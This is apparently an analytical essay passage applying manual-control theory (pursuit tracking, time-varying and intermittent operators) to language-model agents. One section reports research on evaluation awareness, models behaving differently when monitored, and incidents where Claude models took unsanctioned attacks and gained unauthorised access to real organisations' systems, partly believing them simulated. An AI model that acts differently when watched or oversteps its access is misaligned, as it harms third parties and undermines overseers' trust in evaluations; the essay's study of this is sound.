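A pure sine wave is about as predictable as a moving target can be. In several studies that McRuer and Krendel combine, people tracked one sine wave at a time with essentially no lag over a wide range of frequencies.

The crossover model gives very different numbers. With the values measured for K/s (a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds), it predicts that an operator who responds only to the error will follow a sine wave of one cycle per second with a lag of 109 degrees, or 0.3 seconds, and at 1.7 times its amplitude. Anyone who estimated the operator's delay from the sine-wave records would conclude that there was none.

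The person's nerves and muscles are no faster than before. In one demonstration, a subject kept producing a very similar wave, shifted in phase, after the target, the error and the output had all disappeared from view. Studies of people tapping along with a rhythm provide similar evidence. The timing varied by 4 to 6 per cent of the interval. For a tap every half second, that is 20 to 30 milliseconds, far less than the time it takes to react to a sound or a light.

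How people do this depends on the frequency:

| Cycles per second | How a practised operator follows the wave |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | corrects the error |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | uses feedforward, with feedback for fine corrections |
| 0.5 to 1 | produces the rhythm internally and uses feedback to stay in step |
| 1 to 2 | produces the rhythm internally and checks it now and then |
| Above 2 | imitates the wave roughly, usually too small and too slow |

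Real signals fall between a pure wave and noise. McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb for noise concentrated around one frequency. People find the noise predictable if its bandwidth is less than half the central frequency, and unpredictable if it is more than 0.8 times that frequency. The heaving deck of an aircraft carrier is one of their examples of a partly predictable target.

Precognitive control works only while the world stays as the operator expects. A driver who overtakes without watching the car alongside will find out too late if it accelerates. An agent that writes a heating timetable and leaves a script to run it has the same weakness, because the script will not adjust for an open window.

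### Why a model fitted in one mode fails in another

Suppose an operator's feedforward is 90 per cent of the ideal, so that Yi·Yc = 0.9. The error in following the target is then

e = 0.1 · i / (1 + Ye·Yc)

A gust of wind that pushes the output by an amount d leaves an error of size

d / (1 + Ye·Yc)

because the target has not moved and feedforward has nothing to respond to. For the same frequency and size of signal, the gust causes ten times the error.

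An analyst who records only target-following and attributes all of it to feedback will fit an operator model with a very high gain, which will predict gust errors ten times too small. A model fitted to gusts will predict target-following errors ten times too large. Both models can fit their own data perfectly. Simulations by Drop and colleagues show the same pattern, with feedforward helping most when the target dominates and hardly at all when disturbances do.

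In the experiments with heated boxes, the prompt for the tool-free version in *Large Language Models for Control* gives the target and the current temperature separately, which makes it a pursuit display. Correlating heater settings with the target's movement would therefore measure a mixture of feedforward and feedback. In the simulated room, the experimenter can prevent this by having the harness report only the difference between the two temperatures, or by keeping the target fixed and disturbing the heater instead.

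In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (2019), Mulder, Pool and colleagues doubt that any single linear, time-invariant model can describe skilled pursuit tracking, because operators learn the statistics of the task while performing it. Mulder and colleagues had already complained in their 2017 review that the field can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". Compensatory tracking is the exception because most real tasks let people see where they are going.

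### The subject who wants to help

Experimenters want motivated pilots, and a good briefing helps to motivate them. But McRuer and Krendel warn that a subject can become so involved that, "despite his intentions to the contrary", he biases the results towards what he thinks the experimenter hopes to find.

Language models can make such guesses too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a system's ability to recognise when it is being tested, and "evaluation invariance" to mean behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for invariance in its written principles for its Claude models. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real.

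The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model considers the same possibility during ordinary work. If it did so 96 per cent of the time there too, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It would be more worrying if the model could tell tests from ordinary work, although a model that considers the possibility of being tested may not act on it.

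Anthropic's own measurement, which cheema describes, is more closely tied to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models.

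Taken at face value, recognition affects what these models do. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. The choice might be trivial or serious, and the awareness might have made the model more or less careful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

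### When the model believes that nothing is real

A model that recognises a test could behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Several incidents in 2026 raised the second possibility.

In one of AISI's security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

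Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which is evidence against that belief being the cause of the attacks.

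This counts against the simple explanation that the model misbehaved only because it believed everything was simulated. The evidence isn't conclusive, because asking the model directly changes the procedure and may draw its attention to something it would otherwise have missed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. That seems right, because a model that attacks in a test because it believes the situation is simulated can be wrong about that, as it was here.

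In other incidents the false belief came from the instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The prompt had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. For a pilot, the equivalent would be a briefing that describes a real aircraft as a simulator.

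XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The possible explanations are improved training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

Sorting the transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test would not resolve such a dispute. Scenarios that look artificial may also differ in other ways, such as how tempting the bad action is. There may also be too few runs to compare. If a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of 500 runs, only 20 runs remain in which it does not. Even if it behaved well in all 20, the evidence would be weak, because a model that misbehaves 14 per cent of the time would still produce 20 clean runs about 5 per cent of the time.

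A better experiment would keep the task the same and randomly vary the cues that suggest a test. The difference in behaviour would then be the effect of the cues. The internal readings could help to answer the separate question of whether the cues changed the model's belief.

### What a change of mode is for

Shifting from compensatory to pursuit control helps pilots follow their instruction to keep the error small. Pursuit control adds feedforward, which reduces the error, and pilots tend to leave feedforward out when it would not help. An analyst who knows the goal can therefore make a reasonable guess at which mode a pilot will use.

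In evaluation awareness, the cue that a model is being tested is unrelated to the task, and the purpose of the resulting change in behaviour is often unclear. The model might take more care because it expects a grade, or less because it thinks the people it could harm are imaginary. It might give the answer it thinks its developers want, or hide a tendency they would correct. Measurements so far do not distinguish well between these explanations. McRuer and Krendel's overeager subject is a closer parallel than the skilled tracker, because he too has a goal other than the task.

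Even that parallel has a limit. A pilot can't follow an unpredictable signal without a delay, however much he wants to please. But refraining from an attack takes no special skill, so a model that would attack in ordinary use may be able to refrain in a test.

It is therefore harder for an agent to make itself look good on a controller measurement than on a test of conduct, but recognising the test could still distort the result. A room whose target temperature follows five sine waves is unlike a real home, and an agent that takes it for a benchmark might reason longer before each setting and track the target more closely than it would at work. The experimenter can check for this by running the same waves under two prompts, one that announces a test and one that describes a greenhouse with a varying schedule, and comparing the gain and phase at each of the five frequencies. If they agree,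 the announcement made no difference to how the agent controls temperature. The comparison would not show whether the agent would switch off an alarm when it thought nobody was testing it.

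## Operators that change while being modelled

Some aircraft have a stability-augmentation system that steadies them. If it fails in flight, the aircraft suddenly responds differently to the pilot's inputs. The describing function that fitted the pilot just before the failure applies to the aircraft with the system working, and the pilot has not yet found the right control law for flying without it.

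### Between two control laws

*Pilot's Detection of Change in Aircraft Dynamics* (Patel, 2024) traces experiments on changes in a machine's dynamics back to 1964, when Young and colleagues altered a machine's gain and reversed its direction of response while people were controlling it. They divided the operator's adaptation into detection, identification and adjustment. Until the operator detects the change, he or she keeps applying the old control law to the changed machine. The operator starts to respond to the change during identification, then brings the error back down during adjustment.

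Patel also gives the settings of a pilot that van Grootheest and colleagues simulated. The controlled element changes from 90/[s(s + 6)], which behaves much like K/s at the frequencies that matter here, to 30/[s(s + 0.2)], which behaves much like K/s². The simulated pilot multiplies the error by one gain and the error's rate of change by another. The first and last rows below show the published values. The middle row comes from applying the same formulas to a pilot who has not yet adapted.

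| Stage | Error gain | Rate gain | Crossover frequency | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law, old machine | 0.09 | 0.036 | 1.5 rad/s | 77° |
| Old law, new machine | 0.09 | 0.036 | 1.8 rad/s | 6° |
| New law, new machine | 0.07 | 0.084 | 2.8 rad/s | 23° |

In the middle stage the loop is barely stable. A disturbance makes it oscillate with a period of about 3.5 seconds, and the oscillations take nearly 20 seconds to shrink to a tenth of their original size.

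Suppose the machine changes halfway through an 82-second run, and the pilot takes five seconds to change control laws. The phase margin averaged over the run is then 49 degrees. That looks comfortable, but the margin is not 49 degrees at any of the three stages: before the change, during those five seconds, or afterwards. A describing function fitted to the whole run would also blend the three stages, though it would not match this average exactly because moments with more movement count more in the fit.

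Changing laws too early is also dangerous. By the same formulas, the new law would make the old machine unstable, swinging about once a second with growing amplitude. An operator therefore has good reason to wait for evidence that the machine has changed before adapting.

It is less clear what evidence operators use to detect that the system they control has changed. A 1969 model in Patel's review assumes that they react to unusually large changes in the error and its rate of change. Barragan (2023), in *Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics*, still found that little was known about how operators detect sudden changes.

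### The case against time-invariant models

In their 2017 review, Mulder and colleagues call the ability to adapt to changing situations a defining attribute of human controllers and, as automation spreads, often the only reason to keep a human in the loop. A time-invariant model does not capture this ability. The usual measurements also miss it, because they need a long record from a fully trained person and average out any adaptation that occurs during it.

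A year earlier, in *Fundamental Issues in Manual Control Cybernetics*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2016) had proposed a remedy. They would first estimate the operator's parameters from existing tracking data, in sliding windows of 5 to 20 seconds, to see how much the parameters vary. They expected some to change faster than others, so an analyst could use a longer stretch of past data to estimate the slow ones.

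The larger step is to adopt linear parameter-varying models. Such a model is linear at any given moment, but its coefficients depend on some other quantity. For the thermostat agent, a simple version would be

heater setting = K(p) · e

where e is the error and p might be the number of readings in the agent's history. The analyst uses the whole record to learn how the gain K depends on p, instead of starting afresh in every window. This works only if p really drives the change, or at least moves with it.

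Mulder and colleagues would then train people on several machines separately, switch machines during a run, and measure how quickly each part of a person's control law adapts to the new machine.

The criticism is fair, but the older method had a purpose. Experimenters hold the task constant and train their subjects thoroughly to reduce the remnant. Without a steady baseline, it would be hard to tell adaptation from noise.

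### Updating the model with every sample

In recursive identification, a computer revises the operator model each time a new measurement arrives. Plaetinck (2018), in *Online Time-Varying Identification and Detection of Operator Adaptation with Recursive ARX*, used a model that predicts the stick position from the two previous stick positions and two error values from about 0.28 seconds earlier, each multiplied by a coefficient. A hundred times a second, the computer repeats these steps:

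1. Predict the current stick position using the latest coefficients.
2. Subtract the prediction from the measured position.
3. Correct each coefficient by a share of the difference. The share is larger when the coefficients are still uncertain.
4. Reduce the stored uncertainty to reflect the new measurement, then divide it by a forgetting factor slightly below 1, which raises it again.
5. Convert the coefficients into an error gain, a rate gain and two parameters for the muscles.

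Without the division in step 4, the uncertainty would shrink towards zero and the coefficients would almost stop moving, even if the operator changed completely. Plaetinck's forgetting factor of 0.99609 gives a memory of 2.56 seconds, so a measurement that old has about 37 per cent of the weight of a new one.

The length of the memory involves a trade-off. Suppose every reading from the thermostat agent gives an independent, noisy estimate of its gain, and the analyst averages them with weights that fade in this way:

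| Memory | Scatter of the average, relative to a single reading | Readings needed to register 90% of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readings | 33% | 11 |
| 20 readings | 16% | 45 |
| 100 readings | 7% | 230 |

Halving the scatter requires roughly four times the memory, so the estimate also takes about four times as long to reflect a change. With one reading a minute, the steadiest estimate in the table would take almost four hours to reflect most of a change.

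Plaetinck's method has other limits. The remnant biases the estimates, and the method cannot update the operator's delay, so Plaetinck held it at 0.28 seconds. A fixed delay is doubtful when the machine changes between K/s and K/s², since pilots' delays are longer with K/s². The method also needs a signal that keeps the operator busy, because in quiet periods old information fades and little new information replaces it.

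### A test with pilots and a button

Plaetinck tested the method on eight people who controlled the pitch of a simulated aircraft. The display showed only the error, and the target followed a sum of ten sine waves. In most runs, the machine changed from the K/s-like form above to the K/s²-like form halfway through a measured period of 81.92 seconds. The change was either almost instantaneous or took about nine seconds to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete. The run-in before the measured period lasted 5, 10 or 15 seconds, so that people could not learn when to expect the change.

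The participants pressed a button when they thought the machine had changed. They correctly detected the change in 88 per cent of the 144 runs that had one. They also pressed the button in about 30 per cent of the runs without a change, mostly when controlling the harder machine, although six of these false alarms came from one person who had not realised that pressing was optional. When the change was gradual, people usually noticed only after it was complete.

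The estimated rate gain, averaged over nine runs, rose clearly for all eight people. Plaetinck then tried two methods of detecting the rise in single runs. One compared the rate gain with its average from earlier runs without a change, and the other with its average over the previous 15 seconds. Both signalled a change if the gain stayed outside a set band for three seconds.

| Reference for the rate gain | Type of change | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Accuracy |
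|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier runs | sudden | 41 | 24 | 7 | 57% |
| Earlier runs | gradual | 41 | 22 | 8 | 58% |
| Previous 15 seconds | sudden | 31 | 30 | 11 | 43% |
| Previous 15 seconds | gradual | 30 | 29 | 12 | 42% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because Plaetinck tuned the band widths on the same runs. But the false-alarm rule was stricter for the algorithms than for the people, since it also counted detections that came too late.

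When the 15-second method correctly detected a gradual change, it dated the change more than four seconds before the person pressed the button. That date was the start of the three-second wait, so a live alarm would have come only about a second before the press.

The difference between averaged and single runs matters for Mulder and colleagues' programme. Adaptation was clear in the average of nine runs, but a detector applied to single runs gave false alarms in about a third of cases or more.

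### An agent whose record keeps growing

The pilots in these experiments changed their behaviour because the machine they controlled changed. A language-model agent's behaviour can drift even when the machine stays the same, because the agent's history keeps growing. Researchers have begun to measure this drift.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied three open-weight models. In one task, a model had to keep writing three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed it towards a conversational style. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. At every turn the researchers measured the divergence D, which is how much the model's predictions of the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted a line:

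change in D by the next turn = a + b · D

If b is negative, D tends to move towards −a/b and settles around that level. The level was 20.4 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, and reminding the model of its goal lowered it to 17.6.

The results suggest that D did not grow steadily over runs of about ten turns, and that reminders helped. They are weaker evidence for a force that pulls the model back, because the same fit would give b = −1 if D scattered at random around a fixed level. A small model also differs from GPT-4.1 on the first turn, so much of the 17.6 may be a constant difference between the two models rather than drift.

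Longer runs can fail suddenly. In Vending-Bench, agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens (pieces of words). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but that every model has some runs that end in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These failures are not clearly linked to the context window filling up. Averaging many such runs could show performance declining smoothly even if it did not do so in any single run.

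*The Horizon Gap* also describes a more specific cause of change. Harnesses often compress a long history to save space, which can silently erase a constraint the agent was supposed to follow. If the thermostat agent lost an instruction to keep the heater below 60 per cent, its control law would change between one reading and the next, even though nothing in the room had changed.

The content of the history matters as well as its length. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to that goal well under pressure to abandon it, but when they received a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift. A describing function measured from an empty history may therefore not apply to an agent that takes over a task halfway through.

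Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of a model reading its own output. An eight-billion-parameter model received a sentence about music, rewrote it, and received its own version back, for 50 steps. Tacheny measured similarity in meaning on a scale calibrated to human judgements:

| Instruction at each step | Similarity to previous sentence | Similarity to first sentence | Stable cluster of meanings |
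|---|---|---|---|
| Make it more fluent, keep the meaning exactly | above 0.8 | settles near 0.75 | yes |
| Summarise it, then negate its main idea | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | mostly below 0.2 | none |

Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop settles or wanders. The experiment supports this only for two prompts, one model and one starting sentence, and the results follow almost directly from the prompts' instructions. Repeated negation might also have produced a regular swing between a statement and its opposite, an oscillating regime that Tacheny defines but did not observe.

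These loops received no outside feedback, whereas a thermostat agent keeps getting new temperature readings. But an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own notes contains a similar loop. The first row suggests that such notes can settle on a slightly different meaning even when the agent is told to preserve the original meaning exactly.

### Five levels of authority

An agent may also change its control law on purpose. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify agents by what they have the authority to change while running. Each level includes the powers of those before it:

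| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting dynamics | Thermostat example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | fixed | follows one heating rule |
| 2 | parameters and memory | time-varying | raises its gain when the heater seems weak |
| 3 | which of several given strategies or tools to use | switched | moves between a simple rule and a planner |
| 4 | how the components connect | hybrid: smooth change with jumps in structure | inserts a temperature predictor before the rule |
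| 5 | its goals and the design of the controller | hybrid, with an evolving objective | decides that saving energy matters more than comfort |

Delays can arise at every level, whether the agent is reasoning, calling tools or choosing a strategy. Eslami and Yu add these delays together, then ask how often the agent can switch strategies without making the control loop unstable.

Two controllers that are each stable can be unstable in alternation, because a switch may leave the system in a state that the next controller handles badly at first. Eslami and Yu track a quantity V that measures how far the system is from rest. Between switches, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ − Lρ. Here γ is the rate with fixed parameters, ρ limits how fast the agent adapts its parameters, and L is how strongly that adaptation disturbs the system. Each switch can multiply V by up to ν. The shrinking outweighs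 the jumps if the average time between switches, τa, satisfies

τa > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

provided that γ is larger than Lρ. In their simulated example, γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2, so without adaptation the minimum is 1.3 seconds. The simulation became unstable at about that point, although the paper gives the boundary as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. With L = 0.8, an adaptation rate of 0.5 would raise the minimum to 3.8 seconds. Above a rate of about 0.76, the formula guarantees stability for no switching interval, however long.

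A harness could enforce such a limit by requiring the agent to wait for clear evidence before switching back. If the agent may switch one way only when the room is half a degree too cold, and back only when it is half a degree too hot, and the temperature changes by at most 0.26 degrees a minute, then switches must be at least 3.8 minutes apart.

Eslami and Yu extend the condition to a "stability budget", in which adaptation, delay and switching all use up part of γ:

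| Simulated case | γ | Adaptation | Delay | Switching | Left over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow changes, short delay | 0.609 | −0.120 | −0.075 | −0.197 | +0.217 | settles |
| Fast changes, long delay | 0.609 | −2.800 | −0.500 | −1.971 | −4.662 | diverges |

The two cases agree with the theory but hardly test it, because they are far apart and differ in all three respects. In the second case, delay and switching alone would exceed the budget. As printed, the equation for the simulated system also omits the adapting parameter, so the simulation cannot show the effect of adaptation.

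The simulations use two fixed matrices and a simple switching rule, not a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the required bounds may be hard to establish for a language model. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that exceeds the budget may still be stable. The hierarchy helps an analyst decide what to record. When measuring a level 3 agent, the analyst should log which strategy it was using, or the fit will mix several control laws.

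### When change is slow enough

A local model, fitted to one stretch of a run, is useful if the operator changes little during that stretch and the stretch is long enough for a reliable estimate. In Plaetinck's experiment, the estimator's memory was 2.56 seconds and the gradual change took about nine seconds. A longer memory would have reduced the noise, but it could not have been much longer without blurring the change.

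In the earlier example of the thermostat agent, the loop has a crossover frequency of 0.3 radians per minute and an effective delay of 1.5 minutes. Suppose the delay grows steadily by half a minute over a six-hour run because the agent reasons for longer as its history grows. The phase margin would fall by about 9 degrees over the run but by less than 2 degrees in any one hour, so a model fitted to an hour of data would be accurate enough for most purposes. The hour would contain nearly four cycles of the 16-minute test wave, which is close to the crossover frequency, but less than one cycle of the slowest waves.

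Suppose instead that the harness compresses the history at reading 200 and loses a note that the heater is unusually strong. If the agent then doubles its gain, the phase margin drops from 64 to 38 degrees within one reading. That change is too abrupt to treat as gradual, however short the window, so the analyst should fit separate models to the readings before and after it. This is easier with an agent than with a pilot, because the harness can log every compression, change of prompt and change of model.

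Researchers can also run many copies of an agent. For example, they can start 100 runs with different test signals and compare what the agents do at reading 200, instead of averaging 100 consecutive readings from one run. This reduces the noise without blurring changes over time, as long as the changes happen at the same reading in every run. It would work for a history that grows at a fixed rate or is compressed on a schedule, but not for the breakdowns in Vending-Bench if they happen at different times in different runs. Researchers would then have to find the breakdown in each run before averaging, which Plaetinck's results show can be unreliable.

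## Intermittent control: acting in separate decisions

A model fitted to one short stretch of a run still assumes that the operator responds to the error at every moment of that stretch. Tustin's gun-layers moved the handle in bursts, so they did not seem to respond continuously. Tustin left the bursts in the remnant, but the British psychologist Kenneth Craik built a theory on them. In a paper published in 1947, after his death, Craik wrote that the human operator behaves "basically as an intermittent correction servo". A servo is a machine that measures its own error and corrects it. Craik's intermittent servo measures the error, carries out a planned correction without further measurement, and then measures again.

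Researchers still dispute whether people control things through separate decisions. A language-model agent normally does. If it controls a heater, for example, it cannot adjust the setting in response to a change in the room until its next reply.

### The second of two jumps

Craik and his colleague Margaret Vince studied people following a target that jumped without warning. When a second jump came soon after the first, people responded to it unusually late. Craik and Vince concluded that people make two or three separate actions a second, as van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013) recount in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*. Craik thought people also do this in smooth tracking, but that it goes unnoticed because they can predict the movements they need.

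Psychologists call the effect the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that a person can choose and plan only one response at a time, so the response to the second jump has to wait. If planning takes 300 milliseconds and the second jump comes 100 milliseconds after the first, that response is delayed by 200 milliseconds, or by 100 if the gap between jumps is 200.

A linear, time-invariant operator cannot produce this pattern. By superposition, its second response should start as promptly as its first.

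For decades, experimenters had measured the effect only in single, discrete movements. *Identification of intermittent control in man and machine* (Loram, Van de Kamp and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method that uses pairs of jumps to tell intermittent from continuous control. Van de Kamp and colleagues then applied it to 13 people who used a joystick to make one dot follow another. The gap between jumps ranged from 0.05 to 4 seconds. For each record, they fitted one linear model, then shifted the time of each jump until the model matched best. The size of this shift was the person's delay for that jump.

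| Controlled element | Delay after first jump | Longest gap at which the second response was late | Largest extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 176 ms | 250 ms | 157 ms |
| K/s | 230 ms | 350 ms | 204 ms |
| K/s² | 287 ms | 550 ms | 256 ms |
| K/s², made unstable | 272 ms | 550 ms | 263 ms |

These figures are for second jumps that reversed the direction of the first. When both jumps went the same way, the extra delay disappeared for all the machines except K. The delay seems to come from choosing a new action, which carrying on in the same direction may not require. If people stopped taking in information for half a second, the delay would not depend on direction.

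A smaller experiment, *Interfacing sensory input with motor output*, found the same kind of delay when people moved their whole bodies. The evidence against a purely linear operator is therefore good for targets that jump. Its implications for smoothly moving targets are less clear, because McRuer and Krendel had already found that their model does not describe the rapid movement pilots make in response to a jump.

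### A controller that waits for events

*Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram, 2014) describes a four-part controller that would behave like Craik's operator.

1. The observer estimates the current state of the controlled element, such as its position and speed. It runs a model of the element alongside the real one and corrects the estimate x̂ whenever the measurement y differs from the expected one:

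   dx̂/dt = A·x̂ + B·u + L·(y − C·x̂)

A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the action u changes it, and C how the state produces a measurement. L sets how strongly each surprise changes the estimate.

2. The trigger compares this estimate with the state that the controller expected when it last made a decision. If the difference exceeds a threshold, and a minimum time has passed, it starts a new decision. Engineers call this moment an event.

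3. The predictor allows for the delay Δ between a decision and its effect. It starts from the observer's estimate and simulates the next Δ seconds, including the effects of actions already under way.

4. The hold generates the action until the next event. It starts from the predicted state and simulates the whole loop as if nothing unexpected will happen. The action is u = −k·xh, where xh is the simulated state and k is the gain.

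Suppose a dot is 10 centimetres to the right of a mark, the stick sets the dot's speed, k is 2 per second and there is no delay. The hold first moves the dot left at 20 centimetres a second, slowing to 7.4 after half a second because the simulated error has shrunk. If nothing disturbs the dot, one decision takes it to the mark. If something pushes it further from the simulated path than the threshold allows, the trigger starts a new decision.

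Ordinary digital controllers use a simpler zero-order hold, which keeps the action constant between decisions. In this example, the dot would keep moving left at 20 centimetres a second, reach the mark after half a second, and be 10 centimetres past it after a full second. With decisions exactly one second apart, it would swing back and forth forever, and with longer intervals the swings would grow. The simulating hold doesn't limit the time between decisions in this way, as long as its model is right.

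The minimum time between events produces a refractory period. In one simulation, Gawthrop and colleagues set this minimum to half a second and briefly moved the target away and back. When the target returned after 0.2 or 0.1 seconds, the controller responded as if the target had stayed away for half a second. With a threshold of zero, decisions come at regular intervals.

*Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, a study of vehicle steering, uses a different trigger. Its model adds up the prediction error over time and acts when the total reaches a threshold, so even a small error can cause a correction if it lasts. In the paper's simplest example, a steady error of 0.1 triggers an action after half a second, and an error of 0.5 triggers one after a tenth of a second.

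Waiting between decisions gives the controller time to work out a better action. Loram, Gawthrop and Gollee, in *Intermittent control of unstable multivariate systems*, describe this as trading bandwidth, the range of frequencies a controller can handle, for flexibility. Van de Kamp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who controlled an unstable machine by gently tapping the joystick, about twice a second, coped better with unexpected changes than people who kept hold of the joystick.

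### Why a good linear fit does not reveal the mechanism

The hold simulates the loop that a continuous controller would produce. Until something unexpected happens, the two controllers therefore take exactly the same actions. A slow disturbance changes little between events, so each new decision catches up with it, and the main sign of intermittency is some extra delay. On average, a disturbance waits half an interval for the next event:

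effective delay = delay + ½ · interval between events

A continuous model with a longer delay can match the behaviour of an intermittent controller. Gawthrop, Gollee and their colleagues call this masquerading, because the intermittent controller can be mistaken for a continuous one.

The two differ more at high frequencies. An operator who samples four times a second gets the same readings from a wave of 3.5 cycles per second as from one of 0.5 cycles per second, an effect called aliasing. The operator then responds to a slow wave that does not exist. But people respond only weakly at high frequencies, and noise obscures much of what they do there.

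Gollee, Mamma and colleagues, in *Frequency-domain identification of the human controller*, tested how much this matters in practice. Eleven adults used a joystick to steady a dot that moved like an unstable pendulum, while a sum of 100 sine waves disturbed it. The analysts fitted three models to each person's response:

| Model | Effective delay, keeping the dot central | Effective delay, keeping the dot still |
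|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no prediction | 106 ms | 97 ms |
| Continuous, with prediction | 213 ms | 193 ms |
| Intermittent, with prediction | 219 ms | 192 ms |

The model without prediction fitted slightly worse for nearly everyone. The other two fitted equally well and gave almost the same delays. On simulated data without noise, the same method could distinguish all three.

The intermittent model's fitted interval between decisions averaged about 0.15 seconds, well below the refractory periods that van de Kamp and colleagues measured with a similar machine. So even if an analyst assumes the operator is intermittent, this kind of data may give a poor estimate of how often it makes decisions.

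### Looking for decisions in the remnant

In a later study, Gollee and colleagues tested whether intermittency explains the remnant by comparing the total power in people's stick movements with the power three models produced. Twelve people controlled a K/s machine and an unstable K/s² machine, the second under three different instructions. The intermittent model contained no noise and made a new decision when the error in its predicted position or speed became too large.

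| Task | Continuous, no noise | Continuous, fitted noise | Intermittent, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/s, keep the dot central | 48% | 97% | 77% |
| K/s², keep the dot central | 36% | 99% | 85% |
| K/s², keep the dot still | 35% | 98% | 88% |
| K/s², intervene as little as possible | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Each percentage is the model's total power divided by the person's. The noise model was bound to do well, because the analysts calculated its noise from the same records, with a separate value at each of 100 frequencies. The intermittent model added only three parameters, two thresholds and a sampling delay, but the analysts also retuned its underlying controller to match the power. This gave it more freedom to fit the data than the three parameters alone would. Matching the amount of power also doesn't show that the model moved the stick at the right moments.

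The comparison between instructions is more informative. When people were told to intervene as little as possible rather than keep the dot still, the noise model needed about ten times as much noise at some frequencies to explain the change, whereas earlier theory had predicted that noise would stay constant relative to the signal. The intermittent model offers a natural explanation, in which the threshold for position errors rose and the typical interval between decisions went from 0.8–1 seconds to about 2. But people told to wait will act intermittently however they normally work, so the other instructions are a better test of ordinary tracking.

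### The case for continuous control

When people follow a slow, steadily moving target, their movement speeds up and slows down two or three times a second. *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern as a side effect of continuous feedback, although it looks like direct evidence of Craik's separate actions.

No one's hand is perfectly steady, and a person's correction arrives about 0.3 seconds late. If a wobble reverses in that time, the correction pushes the same way as the new wobble and makes it bigger. The frequencies that stand out should therefore be

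f = N / (2 · (0.3 + added delay)), for N = 1, 3, 5 and so on

with the delays in seconds and f in cycles per second. Eight people used finger pressure to make a cursor follow a circling target, while the experimenters delayed what they saw:

| Added delay | Predicted main frequency | Measured main frequency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7 per second | about 2 |
| 0.1 s | 1.25 per second | about 1.4 |
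| 0.2 s | 1.0 per second | about 1 |

Another peak appeared at about three times the main frequency, as the formula predicts. The experimenters then added artificial wobbles to the cursor. Without an added delay, people amplified a wobble at two cycles per second. With 0.2 seconds of added delay, they reduced that wobble but amplified those at one and three cycles per second.

These results show that a rhythm of two or three bursts a second is not enough to establish separate decisions, though they don't rule them out. Van de Kamp and colleagues also expect the interval between decisions to lengthen with the delay, so the slowing of the main rhythm fits both theories. The amplified and reduced wobbles are stronger evidence for the continuous theory, because it predicts their frequencies. But a continuous linear model cannot explain why a person responds late to the second of two jumps.

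Human control may combine continuous and intermittent action. *Intermittent Active Inference* summarises a common view that fast reflexes act continuously while slower loops through the brain's cortex act intermittently.

### An agent that takes ten seconds to decide

The harness can log when each call starts and ends, which is enough to show whether a language-model agent is intermittent. A pair of jumps shows how closely such an agent fits Craik's description. Suppose each reply takes 10 seconds, the next call starts at once, and the target jumps just as a call begins. If the target jumps again 2 seconds later, the second jump does not reach the agent until the next call, and the response comes 18 seconds after that jump. If the second jump comes after 8 seconds, the response takes 12. The delay shrinks by one second for every second added to the gap between the jumps, as the single-channel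 explanation predicts, whichever way the target moves.

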